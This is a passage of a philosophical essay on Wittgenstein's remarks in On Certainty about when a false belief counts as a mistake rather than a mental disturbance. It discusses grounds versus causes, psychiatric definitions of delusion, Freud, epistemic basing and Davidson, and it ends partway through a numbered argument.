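# Mistake and delusion: must a false belief have grounds in what a person knows to count as an error of reasoning?

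## What did Wittgenstein say about mistakes and mental disturbance?

People do not call every false belief a mistake. Giving the wrong year for a battle is a mistake, but someone who has lived in Leeds for ten years and sincerely says she spent all ten in Lisbon seems to be in a different kind of trouble. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) wrote about this difference in notes published after his death as *On Certainty* (1969). He suggested that a mistake has a ground as well as a cause, and that we can fit it into what the mistaken person rightly knows. He called some other false beliefs "mental disturbance" rather than mistakes.

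A ground, or reason, is a consideration that the believer takes to support the belief. If Anna sees a wet street and concludes that it rained in the night, the wet street is her ground. A cause is whatever brought the belief about, whether or not it supports the belief. If Ben expects rain only because he woke up in a gloomy mood, his mood is a cause of the expectation but not a ground for it. Grounds are often causes too (seeing the wet street did bring about Anna's belief), so the question about a false belief is whether it has a ground as well as a cause. On one reading of Wittgenstein's suggestion, a false belief comes from faulty reasoning if it has a ground, and from no reasoning at all if it has only a cause. Psychiatrists, judges and anyone who wants to know why a machine printed something false have to draw a similar line.

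### How the notes came about

In July 1949 Wittgenstein sailed to the United States to stay with Norman Malcolm, a former pupil who taught philosophy at Cornell. They discussed two papers by the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, "A Defence of Common Sense" (1925) and "Proof of an External World" (1939). Moore had claimed to know for certain things that people don't ordinarily bother to say, such as that here is one hand and here is another, that the earth had existed long before his birth, and that he had never been far from its surface.

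Wittgenstein objected to Moore's use of "I know". He remarks at §32 that if Moore had said he might of course be wrong about his hand, nobody would have understood him. They would have asked what such a mistake would be like and how one would discover it. At §54 he says that as one moves from claims about a distant planet to claims about one's own hand, a mistake at some point becomes inconceivable, not merely less likely.

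Philosophers now call Moore's examples basic certainties, or hinges, because Wittgenstein compared them to the hinges that must stay put if a door is to turn. A basic certainty is something people take for granted in all their checking and doubting. A woman who has lost her gloves looks in the drawer, the car and her coat pockets, but she never checks whether she has hands. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard (2024), in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, give "There exist people other than myself" as a further example. They disagree about whether a basic certainty is a proposition, but both read Wittgenstein as holding that it is not knowledge. A patient who wakes from an operation with his arms under bandages may well wonder whether he still has both hands, and he may get it wrong. Wittgenstein allows for this at §23 and §25, so whether "I have two hands" is a basic certainty depends on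 the circumstances in which someone says it.

Two of Wittgenstein's literary executors, G. E. M. Anscombe and G. H. von Wright, edited the notes, and Denis Paul and Anscombe translated them. In her preface, Anscombe called the book a single sustained treatment of its topic and denied that it was a selection. P. M. S. Hacker, who re-edited and retranslated the notes in *On Certainty* (2025), says it is a selection. Wittgenstein's last notebooks mix remarks on certainty, colour, and what one person can know of another's mind. Von Wright had prepared a volume that covered all three subjects, but Anscombe went ahead with certainty alone. Von Wright accepted her view in 1969 but had changed his mind again by the late 1980s.

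How much weight the remarks about mistakes can carry depends partly on how they were written and edited. They do not continue the remarks printed just before them. According to Hacker, §66 begins partway through a different notebook. Wittgenstein wrote the remarks from there to §192 in the spring and summer of 1950, and he put only one date in the notebook, 24 April. Anscombe left out remarks from the same notebook. She generally cut material about knowledge and doubt concerning other people's minds, which is close to the subject of a friend whose mind has gone astray. Wittgenstein already had cancer by then, and the treatment stopped him writing from the end of September 1950 to the following March. He made his last entry on 27 April 1951, two days before he died. Anscombe's preface is indisputably right that all of this is first-draft material he never had the chance to polish.

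### From the battle to the table

The remarks from §66 to §75 begin with an ordinary case of being sure. Wittgenstein is quite sure of the date of a battle, but he knows that finding a different date in a recognised work of history would change his mind. He would not then lose faith in his judgement about everything else.

He then tries to imagine a man who keeps making mistakes where other people regard a mistake as ruled out (§67). The man says where he lives, how old he is and what city he comes from. He speaks with the same certainty as anyone else, and shows all the usual signs of it, but he is wrong. Wittgenstein asks how the man relates to his error and what one ought to suppose about that, but answers neither question. The answer seems to matter a good deal, because a man who corrects himself when shown his own passport is in a different state from one who declares the passport a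 forgery.

Wittgenstein goes on to ask what the logician should say here. He uses "logic" in a wide sense, having earlier counted as logic everything that describes a language-game, his term for a practice of using words together with the activities that surround it (§56). So he is asking what place the word "mistake" has in a case like this, not asking for a medical opinion.

At §69 Wittgenstein would like to say that if he is wrong about *this*, he has no guarantee that anything he says is true. He adds that other people will not say that about him, and he will not say it about them. If he turns out to be wrong about his own address, for example, his friends lose one piece of information and start to worry about him, but he seems to have nothing reliable left to check his other beliefs against.

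In §70, Wittgenstein considers being wrong about his own address. He has lived there for months, and has read the street name and house number, received letters and given out the address countless times. If he is wrong about it, he says, the mistake is hardly smaller than if he wrongly believed that he was writing Chinese and not German. He was in fact writing German, and it is hard to think of anything he could have checked that would have been surer than the words he was writing.

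Until §71, Wittgenstein keeps using the word "mistake", even for the man at §67. He then withdraws it. If a friend suddenly came to believe that he had long lived somewhere he had not, Wittgenstein would call this "a mental disturbance, perhaps a transient one", and not a mistake. The word "transient" lets the idea cover the effects of a high fever or a knock on the head, from which the friend might soon recover. Wittgenstein also writes of a "mistake" when the false belief about an address is his own and of a "disturbance" when it is his friend's. This difference may be meaningful, since it would fit what he has just said about the first person at §69, but in a first draft it may well be an accident.

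Wittgenstein concludes at §72 that not every false belief of this sort is a mistake, which allows that some may be. For example, a landlord might give a new tenant the wrong house number. If the postman knew her by name and delivered her letters anyway, and nobody corrected her, she would be wrong about her own address for months, and her false belief would be a mistake.

At §73, Wittgenstein asks how a mistake differs from a mental disturbance, and then how *his treating* something as a mistake differs from his treating it as a mental disturbance. The two questions are not equivalent, because the first is about the friend and the second is about what the people around him do, such as whether they argue with him and fetch the rent book or sit him down and call a doctor.

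Wittgenstein gives a tentative answer at §74, where he asks whether one can say that a mistake has a ground as well as a cause. He means, "roughly", that when someone makes a mistake, one can fit it into what he "knows aright". He gives no example, but suppose a student dates the Battle of Waterloo to 1814. She knows that Napoleon lost at Waterloo and that he abdicated in 1814, and she has wrongly combined these two true things. To correct her, one need only tell her that he came back and that Waterloo was in 1815. The friend at §71 also knows a great deal, including the walk home from the station and his neighbours' names, but his belief that he has been living somewhere else does not fit into any of it. Something must have caused the belief, but nothing he knows gives him a ground for it.

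In §74, Wittgenstein asks a question and then gives a paraphrase that he marks as rough, but he never goes on to assert either. The passage suggests an attractive proposal, that a false belief is a mistake only if it has a ground that fits what the person knows. This report calls that proposal "the grounds test". It is much firmer than anything Wittgenstein wrote, and §74 is not his definition of a mistake.

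The test should also be distinguished from two related ideas, slips and malfunctions. A slip is a failure to do or say what one meant to. Someone who knows that Waterloo was in 1815 but types 1851 has made a slip, and she has no false belief that would need a ground. A malfunction is a failure of a person's faculties, or of a machine's parts, to work as they should. For example, a calculator with one dead segment in its display shows a 6 where there should be an 8. What Wittgenstein calls a mental disturbance sounds like a malfunction, but he does not say that it is one or discuss what goes on in the friend's head.

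In §75 Wittgenstein applies the suggestion to a table, again as a question. If he merely believed, wrongly, that there was a table in front of him, this might still be a mistake. But would it be a mistake if he wrongly believed that he had seen this table, or one like it, every day for several months, and had regularly used it? Bad light or a crate under a cloth could give him a ground for the first belief. Nothing he glimpsed could give him a ground for the second, because months of memories would have to be wrong along with it. The difference between the beliefs lies in how much of his supposed past would also be false.

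Wittgenstein leaves the question there, and by §77 he is asking how many times it makes sense to check a multiplication. But he does not seem to have thought that §74 settled it, because he returns to it in a later notebook. At §195 he writes that if he believed he was sitting in his room when he was not, nobody would say he had made a mistake, and he asks again what the essential difference is between such a case and a mistake.

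### The German words

The 1969 English translation uses "mistake" for two German words. In this passage Wittgenstein writes *Irrtum*, which means an error of opinion (*Über Gewißheit*, 1970, the German edition). Elsewhere in the notes he also writes *Fehler*, a fault in doing something, as when a person misapplies a rule (§28). *Irrtum* is related to the adjective *irre*, which can mean "mad", and at §66, where the English has him not losing all faith in judging, the German idiom is *an allem Urteilen irre werden*. German links error and madness more closely than English does, which may be part of why Wittgenstein felt the need to distinguish them.

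Wittgenstein's word for mental disturbance was *Geistesstörung*, a broad lay term. He did not write *Wahn*, the word German-speaking psychiatrists use for delusion.

*Ursache* translates easily as "cause", but *Grund* is harder because it is both the ordinary German word for a reason and a word for the ground under one's feet. Paul and Anscombe generally chose "ground". Hacker generally chooses "reason", partly because he finds "ground" laboured and partly because "reason" keeps the link with reasoning and rationality. At §4, he replaces their "Grounds for doubt are lacking!" with "For doubting, I lack reasons." He lists §18, §78 and §§90–92 as examples of this policy. If §74 is translated the same way, Wittgenstein is asking whether a mistake has a reason as well as a cause, which makes it plainer that the question is about reasoning. One small drawback is that English speakers also use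 "reason" for causes, as when they say that ice was "the reason" a car left the road. At §74 the contrast with *Ursache* rules that sense out.

The verb behind "fitted into" is *einordnen*, to put a thing in its proper place in an order, as one shelves a book. This requires more than consistency, since a belief might contradict nothing that a person knows and still have no place in that order. When Wittgenstein writes that *er*, "it", can be put in order within what the person rightly knows, the pronoun could refer to either *Irrtum* (mistake) or *Grund* (ground), because both nouns are masculine. The natural reading, which Paul and Anscombe follow, is that the mistake fits in. But the German can also mean that the ground fits in, and the grounds test uses this version. The two readings differ in the student's case. Her ground, that Napoleon abdicated in 1814, is something she knows, but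 her conclusion is false and can only be placed alongside what she knows.

### Mental disturbance and delusion

The nearest term in psychiatry is "delusion", but it does not mean the same thing. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence" (quoted in *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*, 2026). *I was trying to save the world* (2025) reports that the revised text keeps this phrase. The DSM-5 glossary has an older definition, a false belief based on incorrect inference about external reality. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, defines a delusion as a belief that is "demonstrably untrue or not shared by others" (quoted in *Delusion*, a page from CISMeF, a French hospital catalogue). Under this definition, the belief usually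 rests on a faulty inference, is held with conviction, and is corrected by experience only briefly, if at all. Both manuals exclude beliefs that are normal in the person's own culture.

Jealousy is the everyday example. A husband is sure that his wife is having an affair. He takes a restaurant bill and a late train as proof, and nothing she shows him changes his mind. He may even be right. *When Delusion Becomes Reality* (2026) reports on a patient who for six years held an unshakeable belief in a spouse's infidelity, based on odd expenses and changes of routine. Part of the belief later proved true. The report nonetheless argues that the way the patient formed the belief and held on to it supports a diagnosis of delusion. It cites the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers, who accepted that a delusion can be true.

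A delusion need not be false, whereas §§71–75 are only about false beliefs. A delusion is also fixed, or nearly so, while the friend's disturbance may be over in a day. The DSM-5 phrase concerns what happens to a belief when contrary evidence turns up, while §74 concerns how the belief fits into what the person knows, and a belief could meet either criterion without meeting the other. The oddest difference is that, on the glossary and ICD-11 wordings, the typical deluded person has made a bad inference. That sounds like an error of reasoning that has some ground, which is what Wittgenstein suggests a *mistake* is. The jealous patient did offer considerations, and if a restaurant bill counts as a ground, that patient meets at least half of the grounds test.

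### What the remarks leave open

Wittgenstein does not say in §74 whether a ground has to be a good one, or whether the believer must be able to state it, so the passage does not help us decide whether the bill counts as a ground. If any consideration will do, very few beliefs will lack a ground, since people can nearly always come up with something when pressed. But if only good considerations will do, many plain blunders stop being mistakes. With his "i.e.", Wittgenstein treats having a ground and fitting into what one knows as roughly the same thing, but they look different when a person has a strange reason for a strange belief.

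He is no more definite about how much has to fit. The student's error about Waterloo affects almost no other beliefs, the friend's imagined past affects nearly all of them, and most false beliefs lie somewhere in between. Someone might be wrong, for example, about having used the table for a week, or twice, or on one evening at a party. Wittgenstein said that there is no sharp boundary between the cases of the planet and the hand (§52), and he would probably have said the same here. A distinction can be useful without a sharp boundary, but somebody has to decide the middle cases.

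Wittgenstein does not say who decides whether a false belief is a mistake or a mental disturbance. In the second version of his question at §73, he himself treats the belief as one or the other. At §79, he imagines saying that he is a woman and then explaining the error by saying that he had not checked. He writes that people would not accept this explanation, using the German *man* ("one") to refer to people in general. He does not consider the view that the friend at §71 presumably has on the matter.

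## What does it take for a false belief to have a ground?

Wittgenstein had contrasted reasons and causes long before he wrote §74. In the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students at Cambridge in 1933–34, he imagines showing someone a coloured sample and telling him that he calls this colour "red". Later he asks the person to paint a red patch, and then asks why he chose that colour. The painter might answer that Wittgenstein called the sample red and that the patch matches it, which is a reason. Or he might answer that he heard the word "red" while looking at the sample, and that hearing the word has brought the colour to mind ever since. Wittgenstein says this second answer gives a cause and not a reason. Both are natural answers to "Why?", and Wittgenstein blames this double use of the word for much of the confusion between reasons and causes.

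A reason shows a way that leads to the action. Wittgenstein compares giving a reason to giving the calculation by which one arrived at a result. *The Chain of Reasons*, a paper on these remarks, takes reasons in this sense to be considerations that a person could put into words in answer to "Why?". A claim about a cause is a hypothesis, which needs the support of a run of similar experiences. The painter can state his reason without such evidence, but to support a claim about the cause, one would have to find, say, that people who hear the word next to the sample regularly go on to paint that colour.

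The comparison with calculation suits false beliefs well. If a pupil gets a wrong total, the teacher can check his working line by line until she finds the mistake, but if he hands in only the number, she has no working to correct and can only wonder where the number came from.

But there is a difficulty here too. Wittgenstein allows that the painter may have painted "automatically" and only afterwards, when asked, pointed to the sample and shown that it matched. He counts this as giving a reason, though he calls it a justification *post hoc*. So a reason may describe the road a person took or merely a road he could have taken, and §74 does not tell us which of these a mistake needs. (Some sixteen years also separate the *Blue Book*, which is in English, from the notebook that contains §74, and *Grund* may not mean there exactly what "reason" meant earlier.)

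### A missed train

According to §74, a mistake can be fitted into what the mistaken person rightly knows. This could mean at least three things, which an ordinary case illustrates.

Marta wants to catch the Saturday train to the coast. She reads in a railway leaflet that the train leaves at 9.40, so she arrives at the station at 9.35. The train left at 9.25. Her leaflet was last summer's, and the winter timetable came into force six weeks ago.

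On an *inference reading*, Marta's false belief fits into what she knows because she inferred it from things she knew. She knew which time the leaflet gave and that the railway's leaflets had been right before. But she can't have validly deduced a false belief from things she knew, because whatever is known is true, and a valid deduction from true premises always has a true conclusion. Either she made the kind of inference that usually works but can fail (the leaflets have been right before, so this one is right), or she silently added a premise that she did not know, namely that the leaflet was current. Other people go wrong because one of their steps is invalid. In each case there is a gap between what the person knows and what she concludes, so the inference reading must allow some gaps if it is to count anything as a mistake.

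On an *explanation reading*, Marta's false belief has a ground because someone else can explain it from what she knows. The clerk at the ticket window sees the old leaflet in her hand and understands why she has the belief, whether or not she went through any inference. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that anyone who attributes a false belief to a person should give roughly this kind of explanation.

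On a *correction reading*, the belief fits because Marta could recognise the error using what she already knows. She knows what month it is and that the railway changes its times in the autumn, so she need only look at the dates on the cover. Wittgenstein gives this reading some support in §66, where he says that he may be sure of something and still know which test could show him that he is wrong.

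In the German of §74, Wittgenstein writes that the mistake *läßt sich einordnen*, roughly "can be put in its place", without saying who puts it there. It could be Marta on the way to the station, the clerk, or Marta ten minutes later.

In the original story, all three readings make Marta's belief a mistake. Suppose instead that she never looked at the leaflet. She caught the 9.40 every Saturday last summer, and this morning she put on her coat at a quarter past nine without thinking about the time. She made no inference, unless we invent one for her. But the clerk can still explain her belief from what she knows, and she can still see where she went wrong. Almost everyone would readily call this a mistake. The inference reading therefore seems too narrow, unless it also accepts the ground Marta would give if asked ("it always went at 9.40"), which is a *post hoc* justification like the painter's.

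Suppose that Marta's sister is flying to Madrid that day at 9.40. Marta has been repeating the time to herself since breakfast so that she remembers to send a message, and as a result she now believes that the train leaves at 9.40. Here too, somebody could explain her false belief from something she knows. But she would never say that the train leaves at 9.40 *because* the flight does. Her knowledge of the flight caused the belief but gave it no support. The explanation reading still counts the belief as having a ground, so it loses the distinction between a ground and a cause that §74 was meant to mark. To repair the reading, one would have to require that the explanation mention only things Marta takes to support her belief, and then the observer's role would add little.

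A visitor who has never taken a train in this country is a problem for the correction reading. His leaflet has no date on it, and he doesn't know that the times change with the seasons, so nothing he already knows would expose his error. He still made an ordinary mistake, as did the student who dated Waterloo to 1814 before someone told her that Napoleon had come back. Requiring that people be able to find their own errors unaided is therefore too strict. It is more plausible to require only that they know enough to recognise a correction when they are given one. The visitor does, because he knows what a ticket clerk is and what an empty platform means, and once the clerk shows him the new timetable he can see what he got wrong and why.

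Finally, suppose that Marta did read the old leaflet, but when the clerk shows her the new one she replies that the railway printed it this morning to stop her leaving town. At 9.35 she had an ordinary ground for her belief. At 9.50 she believes the same thing about the same train and can still point to the same leaflet, but most people would no longer say she had merely made a mistake. The belief has the same origin as before, so nothing has changed on the inference reading, but a great deal has changed on the correction reading. This favours the correction reading, though it has the awkward consequence that whether a belief counts as a mistake may depend on what the believer does later.

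Of the three, the weaker correction reading is closest to how people ordinarily use the word "mistake", but it doesn't require a false belief to have a ground. When Marta mixed up the train and the flight, she had no ground for her belief, yet she would correct herself as soon as she saw the departure board. So having a ground is separable from fitting into what one knows, though Wittgenstein joins the two with a rough "i.e."

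### Errors without grounds

That mix-up is already a problem for the grounds test. Several other familiar kinds of error look as though they lack grounds too.

Slips don't undermine the test, provided that we can tell them from false beliefs. Stoutland, in *Realism and Anti-Realism in Davidson's Philosophy of Language, II*, describes someone who stands in front of a bus and says "That is a big truck". He may have mixed up the words, which would be a slip, or he may really believe that the vehicle is a truck. Stoutland points out that a few questions would usually settle which it is. But a slip can later produce a false belief. If Marta means to write 9.25 in her diary but writes 9.52, and believes it when she reads it the next morning, her ground for that false belief is her own diary entry.

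In a miscalculation, a false belief can have a ground even though the step that made it false has only a cause. Suppose a shopkeeper multiplies 25 by 13. He writes 75 for three times 25 and 250 for ten times 25, but forgets to carry the one when he adds them, and gets 225 instead of 325. His ground for believing that the answer is 225 is the working on the paper. He has no ground for leaving out the one, because he did not take anything to support leaving it out, and he would put it back as soon as anyone pointed to the column.

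The ground of a mistake explains why a person believed what she did, but it need not explain why she got it wrong. Wittgenstein asks at §74 whether a mistake has a ground *as well as* a cause, and this wording allows for both explanations.

In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein doubts that a further rule could separate miscalculations from results that nobody could have got wrong. At §26 he asks what use such a rule would be, since people might go wrong in applying it too. We learn what counts as a mistake in using a rule by practising its use (§29), and at §44 he says that people learned that certain sums admit no miscalculation by learning to calculate, not from a rule. If so, a teacher who says that a pupil "was multiplying, but got it wrong" relies on skill gained through practice. She can treat the wrong line as a mistake in multiplying because she sees enough correct multiplication on the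 page, which she would not see on a page of random digits.

This helps answer an apparent objection to §74. Moyal-Sharrock (2016) writes in *The Animal in Epistemology* that a mistake "results from negligence, fatigue or ignorance". She contrasts this with someone who believes that she was never born, whom we cannot call mistaken. But fatigue seems to be only a cause, since nobody takes her own tiredness as support for the view that 25 times 13 is 225. If fatigue is enough to make a false belief a mistake, then it seems a mistake does not need a ground.

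In most cases, fatigue explains the missing one and the working explains the belief. Negligence explains why Marta fails to look at the cover of the leaflet, and ignorance explains the visitor's failure, since the visitor had no idea there was anything to look for. Moyal-Sharrock's three causes explain why a person fails to catch an error, while the person's ground explains why they hold the belief. Moyal-Sharrock cites §74 when she says that doubt without rational motivation may have pathological causes, so she evidently does not mean that any cause is enough to make a false belief a mistake.

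Sometimes, though, fatigue alone explains a false belief. A nurse coming off a double shift is sure that it is Tuesday when it is Wednesday. If asked why, she may say only that it feels like Tuesday, which is barely a ground, and she may not even offer it as one. Yet this is clearly a mistake, and she can correct it by looking at the rota. Her case and the mixed-up flight time suggest that the grounds test, taken strictly, is false of small, easily corrected errors. People make many such errors, and the friend in §71 is remarkable partly because his is not one of them.

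A wrong guess usually isn't a false belief. Someone who guesses that there are "four hundred" sweets in a jar usually doesn't believe that there are exactly four hundred. Estimates are harder to classify. The *Blue Book* lists several ways of judging a length by eye. One man says that a building has four storeys of about fifteen feet each, so it must be about sixty feet high. Another imagines a tall man reaching up to the point in question. A third says "I don't know; it just looks like a yard". The first man has given something very like a calculation. The third has not, but if he believes what he says and the thing is four feet long, he is still mistaken.

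A defender of the grounds test could reply that the look of the stick is his ground for the estimate. This reply has some merit, since he can describe the look and would withdraw his estimate if he learned that the light was poor. But it makes it rather easy for a belief to have a ground. Someone who accepts the look of a stick as a ground will find it hard to deny that a day's feeling like Tuesday is a ground for believing that it is Tuesday.

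Wishful beliefs also raise the problem. A mother cannot bear to think that her son stole the money, so she believes that he didn't, but he did. Her wish is a cause of her belief, not a ground for it, because she doesn't think that wanting him to be innocent makes him so. In practice she will also have things to say in his defence, such as that he was always a truthful boy. Her wish probably works by making the truthful years vivid and the missing banknotes easy to explain away, in which case she has grounds and weighs them badly. If she had nothing to say in his defence, then by the grounds test she would not be making a mistake, but we would not call her mentally disturbed either. §74 has no word for false beliefs that fail the grounds test without being signs of mental disturbance.

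### Freud's division

In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), Sigmund Freud distinguishes errors, illusions and delusions largely by what motivates the believer. He classes as errors Aristotle's belief that vermin develop out of dung and the belief, once held by doctors, that sexual excess caused *tabes dorsalis*, a disease of the spinal cord. He calls Columbus's belief that he had found a new sea route to India an illusion, because his wish had so clear a part in it. For Freud, a belief is an illusion when the fulfilment of a wish is prominent in its motivation, whatever its relation to reality, so an illusion can be true. A poor girl may have the illusion that a prince will come for her, and Freud remarks that this has happened. Delusions also come from wishes, but Freud takes conflict with reality to be essential to them.

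Freud can easily describe the mother who trusts her son without calling her a poor reasoner or deluded, which is a real advantage of his scheme. Both schemes classify the doctors the same way. The doctors had a ground, since *tabes dorsalis* is a late effect of syphilis and they must have seen it often in men with many sexual partners, but they drew the wrong conclusion from what they knew.

Columbus had many grounds for his belief, including calculations that made the earth much smaller than it is. He therefore made a mistake by the grounds test, but had an illusion by Freud's division. These verdicts are compatible, and Freud speaks of the part that Columbus's wish played "in this error". A wish can make someone calculate carelessly, or accept a convenient figure without checking it, and he then reaches by reasoning a false conclusion that he also wanted to believe. Freud's categories therefore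 overlap, and we cannot tell from the presence of a wish whether the person also reasoned.

Freud sorts beliefs by motive, but the motives he has in mind may well count as causes in Wittgenstein's sense. In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein notes that people often say they know their own motives, while a cause can only be conjectured. The wishes that matter most to Freud are often ones the believer would deny having. An analyst has to infer them, perhaps from dreams or from a pattern in the patient's life, so by the standard of the *Blue Book* the analyst's claims about them are hypotheses about causes.

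Later in the book, Freud concedes that his own hopes for science may be illusions too. He says they still lack the character of a delusion because they can be corrected, and that he and others who think as he does will give them up if experience goes against them. This criterion is close to the correction reading of §74, and it separates the Marta who thanks the clerk from the Marta who accuses the railway without mentioning wishes.

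### Having a ground and believing for it

Even if a mistake needs a ground, having one is not enough to make a false belief an error of reasoning, because a person can have a good ground for a belief but hold the belief because of something else.

Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the *basing relation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a well-known example from Keith Lehrer. A lawyer's client has certainly committed seven murders, and everybody assumes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer, who is superstitious, reads the cards and comes to believe because of them that his client is innocent of the eighth. He then goes back over the evidence, finds a complicated line of reasoning that really does show this, and sees that it is good. But the crimes are so horrible that he, like everyone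 else, badly wants the murderer of all eight victims to have been found, and only his faith in the cards, not the reasoning, can overcome that desire. Lehrer thought that the reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman was unconvinced, because if the lawyer really fixed his belief solely by the cards, it seems wrong to say that he knows, or even that he has a justified belief.

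In Lehrer's story, the client is innocent. Suppose instead that he is guilty, and that the lawyer's careful reasoning relies on a witness who got the day wrong. The lawyer now has a false belief and a ground for it, and the ground fits with much else that he knows about the case. But if the witness corrected the date, the lawyer would still believe in his client's innocence, because the cards would not have changed. His reasoning did go wrong, but it is hard to see his belief as the result of that error, since the belief does not rest on the reasoning.

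Requiring that the ground also cause the belief is still not enough. Alvin Plantinga imagines suddenly seeing Sylvia, getting flustered, and spilling hot tea on his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his ground for that belief. Marta's confusion over the flight is similar. What she knew about the flight caused her belief about the train, but not in the way a ground must.

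Ru Ye offers a way to exclude such routes in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*. On Ye's account, a belief rests on a reason when the reason causes the belief because the person believes that the reason supports it. Marta does not think her sister's flight time supports anything about trains, so her belief does not rest on it. In the ordinary story, the leaflet convinces her because she thinks railway leaflets are good evidence about trains, so her belief does rest on it. The lawyer thinks his argument supports his client's innocence, but the argument does not cause him to believe that his client is innocent. Ye's account seems to be what the grounds test needs, at least for beliefs people form by reasoning.

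*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) describes several competing accounts of what makes a reason the ground of a belief. Some philosophers look only at whether the reason seems good to the believer, some at whether she would be inclined to give up the belief if she lost the reason, and some at what she would say in its defence. The lawyer's false belief rests on his argument if the argument only has to seem good to him. It probably also does if the test is how he would defend the belief, because a lawyer is unlikely to mention the cards in court. It does not if the test is whether he would give up the belief when the argument fails. Marshall Swain's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers at length, more readily counts the argument as a ground. Roughly, Swain counts a reason that played no part in causing the belief, as long as it would have caused the belief if the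 actual cause had been missing and the person had still held the belief.

Wittgenstein would probably have objected to any search for the right kind of cause. *Two Orders of Things* contrasts his separation of reasons from causes with the now orthodox view in the philosophy of action, inspired by Donald Davidson, that a person's reason for acting is the cause of the action. But the lawyer is a problem for the *Blue Book* too. He can give an argument that leads to his belief, and if he is ashamed of relying on the cards, he may sincerely tell himself that he reached the belief through that argument. Something must make this false, and the most natural candidate is that the argument made no difference to what he believed.

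An observer can test whether a belief rests on a ground by taking the ground away and seeing whether the belief goes with it. The jealous husband, for example, points to a restaurant bill as proof of an affair. If his wife shows that the bill came from a colleague's leaving dinner and he remains exactly as sure of the affair, the bill was probably not the basis of his belief. The test can mislead, because he may have other grounds, and people reasonably keep many beliefs after the original grounds have gone. Most of us believe that tigers are native to Asia but have no idea where we learned it. The husband's response still counts against him because he had offered the bill as proof and felt no need to reconsider once it was explained.

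### How much must a person have right?

The grounds test also requires that the ground fit what the person *knows*, which becomes a problem when one false belief leads to another. Marta thinks that her train leaves at 9.40, so she also thinks that she will reach the coast by eleven. Her ground for the second belief is that the train leaves at 9.40, which is false, so she does not know it. If every ground had to be something known, her belief about the train time could be a mistake but her belief about her arrival could not, which is absurd.

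The obvious repair is to follow the grounds back until one reaches something that she does know, such as what was printed on the leaflet. Kevin McCain would not say that her belief about her arrival is *based* on the leaflet, because in his theory basing does not pass along a chain of inferences, but he allows that a belief can depend on things further back. Dependence is enough here. The repair has a cost, however. A man who is wrongly convinced that his neighbour has bugged the kitchen may conclude, quite sensibly, that he should not discuss his money there. If nothing he knows lies at the bottom of his conviction about the neighbour, the repaired test denies that his conclusion about the kitchen is a mistake, although the inference that led him to it was faultless. (Some psychologists think that such convictions are themselves inferences from strange experiences, in which case there would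 be a ground at the bottom after all.)

In "Thought and Talk" (1975; Portuguese translation 2013), Davidson argues that a person's beliefs about a subject could not all be false. He begins with the problem of interpreting another speaker. Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what she takes it to mean and what she believes. An interpreter who knows neither has to make an assumption about one to work out the other. Davidson's solution is to assume that most of what the speaker believes is true.

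Davidson thinks the nature of belief justifies this assumption. We identify a belief by its place in a pattern of other beliefs, and the pattern determines what the belief is about. Nobody can be right or wrong about a thing without already having "endless true beliefs" about it, in the English wording that Stoutland quotes. Davidson's example is the ancients who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. Our earth is one of several large, cool, solid bodies that go round an enormous hot star, and he asks whether we can be certain that someone who believed none of that was thinking about the earth. He does not answer, and says his purpose is served if the question makes us less confident. A single false belief does not stop us from identifying the others. But the more a person has right about a thing, the clearer her errors about it are, and too many errors make it unclear what her beliefs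 are about.

The example seems a little too strong. A farmer who has never heard of the solar system can stamp on the ground and say "this", and it is hard to believe he has failed to pick out the earth. But the general point still holds, because he has plenty of other true beliefs about what he is stamping on. It also applies to Marta. We can say she is wrong about the Saturday train to the coast because she is right about the station, the railway company and the day of the week. Without any of these true beliefs, it would be unclear which train her belief is about, or whether it is about a train.

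Davidson thus gives a reason for what §74 only suggests, that an error needs true beliefs around it. He also holds that disagreement about what is most evident damages understanding more than disagreement about theory does. Wittgenstein makes a related contrast between a distant planet and his own hand, and Davidson's argument helps to explain why the difference should matter to anyone trying to understand a speaker.

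If Davidson's argument works, *every* false belief, including the most disturbed, needs a background of true ones, so having that background cannot distinguish mistakes from other false beliefs. The friend in §71 who imagines that he has long been living in another house must be right about a good deal concerning houses, streets and living somewhere, or his belief would not be about that at all.

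The background also plays a different role from a ground. If Marta knows that the Saturday train is green and has a buffet car, this helps to settle which train she is wrong about, but it gives her no reason to think that it leaves at 9.40. Davidson does ask for more than true beliefs. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that he also requires an interpreter to find a person broadly rational and consistent, judged by everything she says and does. This comes closer to requiring grounds, since a rational person's beliefs support one another. But the requirement applies to what she says and does as a whole, so she may meet it and still have an occasional belief that nothing supports.

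The two uses of "fitting" also differ in meaning. Stoutland takes Davidson to hold that a sentence is true because it fits with other sentences that competent speakers hold true. Whether or not that reading is right, §74 requires a kind of fit that a *false* belief can have. Marta's belief about the 9.40 fits with the leaflet, the summer Saturdays and her confidence in the railway, even though the train has gone.

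## Why can some false beliefs not be mistakes?

Marta could discover that she was wrong about her train because the station had a clerk, a departure board and an empty platform. For some beliefs, it is hard to think of anything that could show a person that the belief is false. Wittgenstein says at §54 that somewhere between the distant planet and one's own hand, a mistake "has ceased to be conceivable". If he is right, a person who holds a false belief about such a thing has not made a mistake at all, not even an extremely unlikely one.

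### How a mistake comes to light

At §54 Wittgenstein argues briefly that a mistake is not conceivable everywhere. If it were, it would also be conceivable that all our statements about physical objects are wrong, which he compares to our having miscalculated in every calculation (§55). But the absurdity of universal error does not show that any particular statement is immune to error. Each might be wrong even if they could not all be wrong together, just as any runner in a race might come last although they can't all come last. Wittgenstein seems to have seen this later, since he writes at §519 that some empirical judgement or other must be beyond doubt, but that it seems impossible to say this of any individual one. At §628 he applies the point to names, saying that people could go on using names even if he were wrong about his own, but that it makes no sense to suppose that most people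 are wrong about theirs.

A better argument can be assembled from remarks he wrote months apart:

1. If a false belief is a mistake, we can say what finding it out would be like.
2. Anyone who finds out a mistake takes other things for granted while doing so.
3. People take some things for granted in all such checking. These are the basic certainties.
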